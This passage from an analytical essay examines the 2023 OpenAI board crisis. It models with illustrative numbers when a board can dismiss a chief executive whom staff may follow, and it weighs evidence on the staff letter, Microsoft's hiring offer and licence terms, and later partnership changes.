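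Some economists would be less worried about a board with limited power. Adams and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Almazan and Suarez in which a board that can always dismiss its chief executive uses the threat of dismissal to cut that person's pay after the hard work is done. A chief executive who foresees this works less, so the company may do better with a board that finds dismissal difficult. The argument is reasonable for effort and pay, but it is less persuasive where the board wants to stop the chief executive from doing something, because greater effort might then make matters worse.

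### A threshold for dismissal

The ideas above can be put together in a simple calculation of when a board should dismiss a leader whom others may follow. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for OpenAI. It uses five quantities:

- *v* is what the company's whole working capability would be worth to the board under a new leader.
- *k* is what the company is worth to the board if the old leader stays.
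- *w* is what the whole capability would be worth to the board if it left with the old leader.
- *c* is the cost of the disruption that the dismissal causes.
- *a* is the following share, the fraction of the company's working capability that leaves with the dismissed leader.

"Worth" here means worth by the board's own aims. A charity's aim is its mission, not its share price, so any of the first three values can be negative. Zero means the capability neither helps nor harms the mission. The share that follows the chief executive measures capability, not headcount, so ten people who know how to train the next model may count for far more than ten people in a department the company could rebuild in a month.

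If the board keeps the leader, it has *k*. If it dismisses the leader, it keeps the fraction 1 − *a* of the capability, sees the fraction *a* go elsewhere, and pays for the disruption. The total is (1 − *a*)*v* + *aw* − *c*. Provided that the board values the capability more under its own control than elsewhere, dismissal is better when

*a* < (*v* − *c* − *k*) / (*v* − *w*).

The numerator is what the board would gain from the dismissal if nobody followed the leader. The denominator is how much worse off the board would be if everybody followed than if everybody stayed.

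Suppose *v* is 100, *c* is 10, and there are two boards. One thinks the old leader is mediocre or somewhat untrustworthy and values the company under that leader at 60. The other thinks the leader is doing harm and values the company under that leader at −20.

| What happens to the capability that leaves | *w* | Dismissal pays if *k* = 60 | Dismissal pays if *k* = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disperses and has little effect | 0 | below 30% | even if everyone leaves |
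| It regroups somewhere the board thinks worse | −50 | below 20% | below 73% |
| It regroups somewhere acceptable | 50 | below 60% | even if everyone leaves |

To check the 30%, suppose exactly 30% of the people leave and disperse. The board keeps capability worth 70 and loses 10 to the disruption, which leaves 60, the same as if it had done nothing. If the same people regroup at a company the board distrusts, the board loses another 15 and should have kept the leader.

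Where staff go can matter as much as how many leave. A charity might calmly dismiss its director even if more than half the staff would follow, as long as they are likely to join a sister charity with the same aims. It should be much more careful if they are likely to join an organisation that would use their skills against its purposes.

The board with *k* = −20 would rather see the company close than leave the leader in charge. Some people have read that attitude into Toner's reported remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If everyone disperses, this board gets −10, the loss from the disruption, which is still better than −20. If everyone regroups at a worse place, it gets −60, because the work it wanted to stop continues there.

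An offer of jobs to a whole team can therefore weaken a board's position in two ways, by making more people likely to leave and by keeping them together. Suppose that the directors with *k* = 60 expect 15% of the company's capability to leave and disperse. Dismissal is worth 75 to them, so they go ahead. Another company then offers everybody a job, and the share likely to leave rises to 90%. If those people still dispersed, the value of dismissal would fall to 0, and these directors would regret their decision. The directors with *k* = −20 would not, because 0 is better than −20. If the team instead stays together and the directors think that the new employer would use it badly, so that *w* is −50, the value of dismissal falls to −45 and both boards would do better to take the leader back.

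Not every such offer has this effect. If the new employer is acceptable to the board and *w* is 50, dismissal is worth 45 even when 90% leave. Directors with *k* = 60 would still do better by keeping the leader, but directors with *k* = −20 would do far better by dismissing them. For Microsoft's offer, *w* would depend on who controlled the research there and which rules they had to follow.

The board's competence also matters. Handling the dismissal badly raises *c*, and having no convincing successor ready lowers *v*. With *k* = 60 and dispersal, raising the cost of disruption from 10 to 30 cuts the threshold from 30% to 10%. A board can therefore lose the ability to dismiss a leader even if rival employers' offers don't change.

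### Uncertainty, reputation and later leaders

The calculation treats the share of staff who would follow the chief executive as known, but the directors have to vote before they know it. The staff may not know it either, because an engineer's decision to leave may depend on how many others they expect to go.

Directors who try to deal with this by using averages will be too optimistic. Suppose there is an even chance of a small departure, in which 10% leave and disperse, or a large one, in which 90% regroup somewhere worse. The dismissal is worth 80 in the first case and −45 in the second, or 17.5 on average. But directors who use the average following share, 50%, and the average value of *w*, −25, will arrive at 27.5, because they ignore that people are most likely to stay together when most of them leave. If the company is worth 20 to them under the old leader, this mistake will lead them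 to dismiss someone they should have kept.

The formula also assumes that a company loses capability in proportion to the number of people who leave. Many teams do not work like that. A few departures may stop a project, while another department could lose a third of its staff with little effect on its results.

Finally, the calculation covers a single dismissal, but a board may have to deal with other leaders later. The next chief executive can judge how firm the board is by whether it went through with a damaging dismissal or gave way. If the directors with *k* = 60 think that a reputation for firmness is worth 10, their threshold under dispersal rises from 30% to 40%. Binmore and colleagues are sceptical of threats that it would not be in someone's interest to carry out, but concern for reputation can make carrying them out worthwhile. This concern gives less reason to act to directors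 who expect to lose their own seats over the affair, as three of OpenAI's did, because only their successors could benefit from the reputation.

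## Would OpenAI's staff have followed Altman?

On Monday 20 November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. A few weeks later, some of them told a reporter that they had been bluffing. The directors needed to estimate what share of the staff would actually follow Altman, and the signatures were only indirect evidence of that.

### What the staff signed

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Later in the letter, they wrote that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Besides the resignations and reinstatements, they wanted new independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus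 OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The threat was real, but the word "may" committed nobody to leaving, so signatories could still change their minds.

Accounts of how many people signed differ mainly because the number kept rising. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports around 500 at the outset, and the journalist Kara Swisher gave the exact figure as 505, about two-thirds of a workforce that most reporters put at roughly 770. An OpenAI employee posted a running count, which The Decoder (2023) recorded at about 650 and later at 730. *Wired*'s *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports 738 names at 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, which carries the *Financial Times*'s reporting, gives 747 by the end of the day. Those last two figures are about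 96% and 97% of the workforce. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, but nobody seems to have found false ones.

The last signatures are weaker evidence than the first that staff would have followed Altman. Early signers risked trouble with a board that might still win. By late afternoon more than 700 people had signed, and it was probably more awkward to be one of the few dozen who had not. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of a December 2023 *Business Insider* report for the technology site Wccftech, says some employees felt pressure to sign.

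Ilya Sutskever's signature is particularly hard to take literally. He had voted on Friday to dismiss Altman, and on Monday he signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign, himself included. The Irish Times reports that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, and that he signed without saying he would give up his seat. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to "reunite the company". It seems unlikely that he was also planning to work for Altman at Microsoft. Others may also have signed to get the decision reversed, without having decided what they would do if it stood.

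Investors also wanted Altman's dismissal reversed. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff letter. If so, the letter was less spontaneous than it looked, though hundreds of people still chose to sign it.

### Why each decision depended on the others

Engineers willing to join a new laboratory with 700 colleagues might not want to join one with seven. They might be just as reluctant to stay at OpenAI after those 700 had left. Economists call this a coordination problem, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to choose.

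A made-up example shows how employees' decisions can depend on how many colleagues they expect to leave. Let *s* be the share of staff who leave. Suppose leaving is worth 40 + 60*s* to each employee, because a new laboratory is better with more colleagues, and staying is worth 90 − 60*s*, because the old company gets worse as people go. The two are equal when 120*s* = 50, so *s* is about 42%, or about 320 of 770 people. Employees will leave if they expect more departures than that and stay if they expect fewer.

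If another company guarantees everyone a job, the 40 rises to 70 and the tipping point falls to 20/120, about 17%, or roughly 130 people.

| Share of staff who leave | Value of staying | Value of leaving without a guaranteed job | Value of leaving with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| 20% | 78 | 52 | 82 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Everyone | 30 | 100 | 130 |

Even with the job guarantee, an employee who expects to leave alone does better to stay, since staying is worth 90 and leaving 70. The guarantee lowers the number of colleagues each employee must expect to leave before leaving makes sense. In this example, an expected departure of 20% is enough to set off a mass exit with the guarantee but not without it.

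The example also suggests that an outcome in which only some of the staff leave is unstable. If 30% were about to leave, the other 70% would want to join them if jobs were guaranteed, and the 30% would want to stay if they weren't. People in real companies differ in what they want, so the result would be less clear-cut, but a board in this position should probably expect either very few people to leave or most of them.

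This is why the running count mattered. Before Monday an engineer might have known that the people at nearby desks were angry. Once there was a public total, everyone could see roughly how many colleagues had threatened to leave, and knew that everyone else could see it too. Employees did not have to believe that every signatory would leave. If they assumed that only a quarter would, they would have expected about 126 departures at 505 signatures, just short of the 130 or so needed for following to make sense with guaranteed jobs. At 738 signatures they would have expected about 185, which was enough. Without guaranteed jobs, they would have had to believe that 43% of the 738 would leave before it made sense to follow.

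But employees had much less to lose by signing the letter than by resigning. Someone who resigned would give up a salary and possibly a large stake in the company, while a signatory would lose nothing unless the threat failed, and even then could stay, with some embarrassment. The board could hardly punish 700 people for signing. So even employees who wanted Altman back but had no intention of leaving had a good reason to sign. The letter's 97% support therefore doesn't show whether nearly all of the staff were ready to leave or hardly any.

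### Evidence that many would have gone

The best evidence is Friday's resignations, which came before Microsoft's public offer. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says "dozens of other staff" left that day along with Brockman and a few researchers, but other accounts do not confirm this and the court documents suggest a smaller number. Even a handful of departures was a serious loss of capability. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* describes Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as key leaders on GPT-4, the company's main current model, and GPT-5, its planned successor.

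SemiAnalysis reported that most employees showed support for Altman and Brockman online on Saturday night, also before the public offer. This committed them to even less than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of Altman's popularity than of plans to follow him.

The day after the letter came out, Microsoft addressed the most obvious reason to stay at OpenAI, which was money. Kevin Scott of Microsoft publicly promised to hire every OpenAI employee who resigned and to match their pay, according to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Most employees had already signed the letter by then, so they had relied on the assurance that there were jobs for all of them, and perhaps on what colleagues told them about the pay.

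Microsoft expected to spend about $25 billion to keep the promise, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. GeekWire explains that this would have matched the employees' pay and their unvested equity, meaning stakes in OpenAI that they had yet to earn by staying. The figure seems to have come from OpenAI's side. Siegler quotes a report in *The Information*, a technology publication, that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted it to Altman and Nadella. Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with him. That he priced both cases fits the doubt about whether Sutskever would have come.

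Divided among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though the real holdings were very unequal. By November, investors were preparing to buy employees' stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that valuation, $25 billion was 29% of the company. This is a more believable share for its staff to own than Siegler's comparison suggests, because he uses an earlier valuation of $29 billion, which makes the sum look like the price of the entire company.

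Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, writes that Nadella acknowledged at trial offering to pay up to $29 billion, whereas The American Bazaar describes his testimony as an estimate of what the plan could cost. The American Bazaar's account fits the other documents better. Either way, Microsoft had a figure for the cost and still made the promise, so Nadella was probably serious.

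Staff who did not want to join Microsoft had other options. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their pay. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, another AI start-up, invited them to "come run with us". An investor told the *Financial Times* that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. These offers made it easier to resign, which raised the number of staff likely to leave. But anyone who joined Salesforce would not have been following Altman, so the offers may also have made staff less likely to stay together.

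If the directors had stood by his dismissal, Altman would have been more likely to go to Microsoft than most of his staff. He had no equity in OpenAI to lose. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he told the jury in May 2026 he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. He said he returned to OpenAI because he "cared about the mission and the people" and thought it was the last chance to have a laboratory with OpenAI's structure.

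This testimony helped Altman's defence. Musk had accused him of enriching himself at a charity's expense, so he had reason to stress the money he turned down. The testimony at least indicates that he saw Microsoft as a real alternative. He also told his staff on the Monday that they would all work together "some way or other", which would have been odd if he had ruled the job out. It is unclear how close he came to taking it.

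### Evidence that many would have stayed

One employee told *Business Insider* that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the big technology companies, in Sohail's summary. Others described the threat to leave as a bluff to get Altman reinstated. One thought that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

OpenAI's staff also had reason to doubt Microsoft's offer. Its promise to match their pay was verbal and not legally binding, and one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to compensate people for the equity they gave up. Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people and frozen salaries that year, and hundreds of its own staff were reportedly furious about the promise. Its managers would therefore have been under some pressure to weaken it.

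Equity mattered a great deal to these people. Sohail describes a typical package as a base salary of $300,000 or more, plus equity worth $2 million over four years. That comes to $800,000 a year, more than 60% of it in equity, and matches the figure in the title of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Engineers Making $800,000 a Year Prove They Have Leverage* (2023). SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees held stakes worth $10 million or more.

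Many of OpenAI's employees were about to cash in part of their stake through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. (Strictly, the employees held rights to a share of future profits.) The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the deal, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the beginning of December. Thrive had not yet wired the money. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, which carries a Bloomberg report, gives a more cautious account, in which Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, and his absence could jeopardise the sale.

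Employees who went to Microsoft would miss the tender offer, but if Altman stayed away, those who remained at OpenAI would probably miss it too. Their money depended more on his return than on where they worked, so the tender gave them a strong reason to sign the letter and much less reason to stay if the letter failed. Some of OpenAI's investors were also considering writing their holdings down to zero, perhaps to put pressure on the board. This must have made staff more worried about the value of their own stakes under Emmett Shear.

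The same distinction helps in judging whether employees were bluffing. An employee could rank OpenAI with Altman first, Microsoft with Altman second and OpenAI without him last. That person did not want to work at Microsoft but would have gone if Altman had not returned. Another employee might have preferred staying under Shear to moving, which would have made the threat to leave empty. Both could truthfully have said in December that they had never wanted the Microsoft job, so that statement does not show whether they would have left. *Business Insider* also spoke to only a few of the 700 or so signatories, after Altman was safely back and they risked nothing by saying so.

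Visas may have held some people back. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that Salesforce's offer extended to staff on US visas, which suggests that Benioff saw visas as a possible obstacle. Foreign employees on the common H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer willing to sponsor them, so they would have been unwise to resign because of a social media post. It is not known how many OpenAI staff this affected, and it would have delayed most of them rather than stopped them, because Microsoft could readily sponsor visas.

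Most signatories stayed at OpenAI after the board gave them what they asked for, but this does not show what they would have done if it had refused. Of 702 signatories in an analysis of public employment data, only 41, about 6%, had left by September 2024, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low*. Those who stayed clearly liked working at OpenAI under Altman, or liked the pay.

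### How many might have gone, and why the board could not know

It is very unlikely that 97% of the staff would have gone to Microsoft. Some disliked the company, some had better offers, and some had presumably signed the letter because everyone around them had. But at least a few dozen more people would probably have followed those who left on Friday within days.

It seems likely that well over half of the research staff would have left if the directors had held out into December. By then the tender offer would probably have collapsed, and Microsoft would have had time to replace its verbal promise of jobs with contracts. Each departure would also have made OpenAI less attractive to those who remained. Not everyone who left would have joined Altman, and sales or administrative staff, who were less sought after, might have waited longer. The evidence for this judgement is incomplete, and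 the revolt might have faded if Microsoft had been slow with its contracts or Shear had persuaded a few respected researchers to stay.

The directors did not have the later testimony or the interviews, and they could learn little from the letter because staff who were bluffing had signed the same text as staff who would leave. Suppose the directors thought on Monday morning that a mass departure and a mass bluff were equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of nearly everyone signing was 90% if most staff meant it and 70% if most were bluffing. The signatures should then have raised the directors' estimate of the chance of a mass departure from 50% to only about 56%. These numbers are invented, but the change would be similarly small with any numbers in which bluffers sign almost as readily as leavers.

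Asking the staff would not have settled whether they would follow Altman. Those who were bluffing had good reason to continue, and many of the others could not have given a reliable answer because their decision depended on what several hundred colleagues did next. Nadella's public statements were also unclear. The Decoder reported that he said in interviews that Microsoft was already bringing OpenAI's employees on board, but did not explain what that meant. He also said the choice was up to the employees and OpenAI's management.

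The only reliable way to find out whether staff would leave was to refuse the demands and count the resignations. On Monday the board was ready to do this. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the *Financial Times* that the directors were "prepared to test employees' willingness to quit". But such a test is hard to reverse. If 200 researchers had signed contracts with Microsoft by Thursday, reinstating Altman on Friday might not have brought them back.

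## Could the work have continued at Microsoft?

If the directors had held out and most of OpenAI's researchers had gone to Microsoft, the researchers would have needed much more than salaries to continue their work. Training a large model takes computers, data, code and a great deal of money. If the team had been forced to start from scratch, the directors would at least have slowed the work down. That might have suited Emmett Shear, who had publicly said he wanted AI progress to slow significantly. The length of any delay would have depended on how much of what the team used at OpenAI was also available to it at Microsoft.

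### Computers and money

Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used and, under the 2019 partnership, had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Kahn (2023) explained in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that OpenAI could not easily have moved elsewhere because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this computing, were scarce worldwide.

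OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it some protection. SemiAnalysis wrote on Monday 20 November that Microsoft had agreed to deliver supercomputers of certain sizes, but it believed Microsoft was on course to provide far more than the contract required. One machine planned in Arizona was to have more than 75,000 GPUs by the middle of 2024. Microsoft would have owed OpenAI the promised computers whoever ran OpenAI, but it could have given the surplus to Altman's team without breaking the contract. SemiAnalysis also thought Microsoft's lawyers might take back computers already delivered, though this seems to be a guess based on the lawyers' reputation.

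Microsoft could probably have equipped the new team quickly only by giving OpenAI less computing power. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to support the partnership. This assumes that Microsoft was still under the same constraint in late 2023.

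Microsoft could have redirected money in much the same way. The day after the dismissal, Albergotti (2023) reported that most of the $10 billion agreed in January had yet to arrive. Microsoft was paying in instalments, and a significant part was computing rather than cash. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, and Kahn doubted that it could keep going without these payments. OpenAI could have sued if Microsoft had withheld them, but he thought Microsoft could do serious damage before the case got to court. Altman's team would not have had to worry about funding, since Microsoft was ready to spend about $25 billion just on hiring them.

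### The models and the licence

OpenAI owned its models. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and the code that runs them. Microsoft had an intellectual property (IP) licence that let it use the models and some of the know-how behind them.

Outsiders described this licence differently that week. Albergotti wrote cautiously of "certain rights" that would let Microsoft keep running OpenAI's current models if the partnership broke down. SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft had full rights to the weights of GPT-4, including the base model, from which a team can develop new versions. *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, gave the broadest description, calling it a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, including source code, short of artificial general intelligence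 (AGI). All three accounts imply that Altman's team could have kept running GPT-4 at Microsoft.

The exclusion of AGI gave OpenAI's directors leverage of their own, at least on paper. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI (Fortune, 2025), and according to GeekWire such a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and in 2023 nobody could seriously have claimed that GPT-4 did. A declaration would also have come too late to take GPT-4 away from Microsoft.

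Another clause, added with the 2023 investment, was no easier to use. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relays a report that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if the board found OpenAI's technology capable of earning the maximum profit due to investors. Microsoft's share of that profit was $92 billion at the time, and Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation.

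A different restriction could have caused Altman's team far more trouble. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the partnership barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the computing it could use to train a model. They describe the limits in place when Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI business in March 2024. The main agreement dated from before Altman's dismissal, so the limits probably applied in November 2023 as well. If so, the team could have built products on GPT-4 at Microsoft, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to train a much larger successor. Training successors was presumably the purpose of the "advanced AI research team" that Nadella had announced.

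Microsoft had made the promise to OpenAI, so OpenAI's directors would have had to enforce the cap, in court if necessary, against the company that ran their servers and still owed them most of $10 billion. They might have done better to trade it away. With most of the researchers gone, Shear could have offered to lift the cap in return for guaranteed computing or a say in the new laboratory's safety rules. It is unclear whether the directors considered this.

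### Data, code and know-how

OpenAI stored its training data and code on Microsoft's machines, but storing a customer's files does not entitle a cloud company to use them. SemiAnalysis saw the main open question as whether the licence covered the data and code. With free access to both, the team could have started "exactly where they left off". Without it, SemiAnalysis estimated a delay of four to six months. At a new start-up, the delay would have been more than a year.

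These are the best-known outside estimates, but they are rough. SemiAnalysis did not explain how it reached them or discuss the cap on training. It wrote on the Monday, when it believed that OpenAI had "imploded" and that hundreds of technical staff were on their way to Microsoft. Four to six months seems optimistic for a team that would have had to recreate its data and code while its members negotiated contracts and rivals tried to recruit them. If Stratechery was right that the licence included source code, though, the team would have had less to recreate. A delay of a few months to a year seems plausible if OpenAI did not enforce the cap.

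Know-how is harder to move than files. Much of it is experience, such as knowing which training runs went wrong and why, and Microsoft's later difficulties show that a licence is of little use without the people who have that experience. The Decoder, citing *The Information*, reports that Suleyman's team had trouble replicating OpenAI's models after he arrived. He complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. OpenAI's selective sharing also made it hard for Microsoft's staff to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering.

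In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the same point to Nadella. Microsoft's newest model then ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, even though Microsoft had the rights to OpenAI's technology. In Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella replies that the model was small, that Microsoft had trained it on only about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that he did not want to use computing power to duplicate models he could already use. His answer is reasonable, and the contractual cap may also have held Microsoft back until shortly before the interview. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the trouble Suleyman's team had.

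OpenAI's researchers would have brought much of what his team later lacked. They would also have been more useful at Microsoft than at most other companies, because they could have kept working there with models they had built. Stratechery argued that the only doubt about Microsoft's licence had been whether the company would have the talent to exploit it, and that one could say Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI "for $0".

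### Customers

The team would have had to leave ChatGPT behind. OpenAI owned the name and held the contracts with users, and Microsoft's licence to the underlying models would not have given it those users. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of launch and had overshadowed Microsoft's own AI products, so a new chatbot from Altman's team might have struggled against it too, at least until OpenAI's models fell behind.

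Microsoft already had business customers for OpenAI's models. It had built the models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub, and it sold access to them through its cloud service, Azure. Those customers had contracts with Microsoft, so the team could have had large companies using its next model from the day it was ready, which few new laboratories can expect.

### What Nadella told Kara Swisher

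In an interview with Swisher that week, Nadella said that customers need not worry even if OpenAI disappeared the next day. He said Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the innovation and could do alone what it had been doing in partnership. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "OpenAI wouldn't have existed"* quotes his explanation: "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

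He was right about the compute. His claim to have the people depended on how many of OpenAI's staff would come. If he instead meant Microsoft's existing researchers, Suleyman's later difficulties suggest he was too confident. The claim about data may have been true, but SemiAnalysis, which follows the industry closely, did not know whether Microsoft could use OpenAI's data.

Nadella's claim about rights is convincing for existing products, because Microsoft could have kept selling its AI assistants for a long time with GPT-4 alone. The claim is less convincing for "the innovation" if the partnership limited how large a model Microsoft could train. Nadella was mainly trying to reassure customers, who cared more about whether their software would work next month than about who would train GPT-5.

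OpenAI's directors and staff could also hear the interview, and it probably made the job offer look safer than it was. Few engineers would have known about the cap on training, and even fewer would have read the contract.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer used another passage from the interview, in which Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft was not "hands off" and was "below them, above them and around them". According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft's stake in it would not simply vanish if OpenAI imploded. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) reports that he also said the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property, not control of the company. Both statements can be true. Microsoft could not tell the directors whom to employ, but it had less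 to lose than they did if the company fell apart.

### Why Google or a start-up would have been worse

Joining Google or starting a new company would have freed Altman's team from Microsoft's contractual limits, but the team would have given up most of what Microsoft could offer.

| | Microsoft | Google | A new start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Already running OpenAI's work | Plenty, but set up for Google's own models | Hard to find during a shortage |
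| GPT-4's weights | Covered by the licence | No rights | No rights |
| OpenAI's data and training code | Rights unclear | No rights | No rights |
| Training a much larger model | Probably needed OpenAI's consent | Free to do so | Free to do so, given enough computers |
| OpenAI's own computing supply | Could cut it to the contractual minimum | No influence | No influence |

At Google the researchers would have joined a large organisation with its own models, code and research leaders. They could have been productive there, but on Google's projects rather than OpenAI's. A start-up would have given them more freedom but much less computing power. SemiAnalysis thought a start-up would have had great difficulty getting enough GPUs to train a model on the scale planned for GPT-5 before Google or Anthropic, a rival laboratory, did. Microsoft might have supplied the computing power, since Nadella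 had reportedly promised to support Altman whatever he did next, but the start-up would then have depended on Microsoft almost as much as OpenAI did.

The last row of the table matters most to a board. A supplier that hires the staff takes capability away from the company, as a rival would, and can also make what remains less valuable. In the earlier calculation, a board that valued the company at 100 under a new leader and 60 under the old one could dismiss the leader if fewer than 30% of its people would leave and disperse. If the supplier cuts back the extra computing it provides, so that the company is worth only 80 under the new leader, the threshold falls to 12.5%. At 70, the dismissal is not worth its cost even if nobody leaves.

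Microsoft could also veto some of the directors' options after a mass departure. The 2019 agreement required a majority of investors, weighted by contribution, to approve major decisions. GeekWire found that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any such decision. A Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so they were presumably in force in 2023. The directors would have needed Microsoft's agreement to merge OpenAI with another laboratory to replace the missing researchers. They would also have needed it to dissolve the business, even if they had concluded that closing it was better for humanity than letting Altman run it.

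However, Microsoft would have harmed itself by using this power fully, because it was entitled to a large share of OpenAI's future profits and was selling products built on OpenAI's models. A threat to withhold computing from OpenAI would have been hard to believe while its staff were still there. The threat would have become more believable as they left, because Microsoft would have had less to protect at OpenAI and more to gain from equipping the new team.

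### The position in 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their partnership twice since then. Microsoft (2025) summarised the October 2025 agreement, under which it took a stake of about 27% in the restructured business and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI by itself, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods used to develop models would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

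The agreement also gave each company more freedom from the other. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, a limit on computing still applied, but the limit was far above the level used to train the leading models of the day. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business.

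In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed (quoted in Willison, 2026), but two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft from its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technical progress. According to The Decoder, the amendment removed the AGI clause. The announcement covers models and products but does not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether the earlier time limit on them still applies.

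Several of these changes would help a leader who left OpenAI for Microsoft today. Most importantly, Microsoft is now free to train frontier models, which removes what was probably the biggest legal obstacle in 2023. A departing team could also count on Microsoft's licence for several years, whatever OpenAI's board or a panel of experts decided about AGI, and would join a working laboratory. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella discussed seven new models that Microsoft had built itself and said the company was using OpenAI's technology to improve some of its own models.

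Other changes help the board. OpenAI now buys computing from several companies, so Microsoft could do less harm to a new chief executive by withholding capacity. Microsoft also needs OpenAI's researchers less because it now has its own, under Suleyman. Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would also cost far more than in 2023. The 2025 restructuring valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and replacing staff stakes worth even a tenth of that would cost twice what Microsoft expected to pay then.

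Microsoft also has more to lose if OpenAI falls apart. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. Microsoft would therefore have a strong reason to calm a dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, though not necessarily by supporting the board. In 2023 it tried to protect its interests by getting the chief executive back.

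On balance, a dismissed leader who wanted to continue the same research would now find a job at Microsoft more useful, but Microsoft would find it harder to put pressure on the board. The end of exclusivity could change this again, because OpenAI can now license its models to its other suppliers. Any supplier with rights as broad as Microsoft's could offer a departing team both the computers and the models the team had been using.

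## Was it Microsoft's offer or the board's own mistakes?

There are two main explanations for why OpenAI's directors took Altman back. One is that they could not win once Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go together. The other is that they handled the dismissal so badly that they would have lost even without the offer. The answer matters to other boards. A more careful board might have succeeded if the mistakes decided the outcome, but even a well-prepared board could lose to a similar offer if the offer decided it.

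### Why the directors say they gave way

Toner gave the most direct evidence for the first explanation. Luciano-Adams reports her testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone changed the directors' view of "what the best way to pursue the nonprofit mission was" and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement". She was talking about the mission as well as the company's survival. Before the offer, the directors could expect that some of OpenAI's work would stop or scatter if the staff resigned. After it, they had to consider that the same people might continue the work together at Microsoft, outside the charity's control.

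Sutskever said in a deposition that he had stopped supporting the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", as Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. At the trial he blamed the instability that the dismissal had caused and called his change of sides "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra. He did not single out Microsoft. His account fits both explanations, because staff were angry about the dismissal and Microsoft had made it easier for them to leave.

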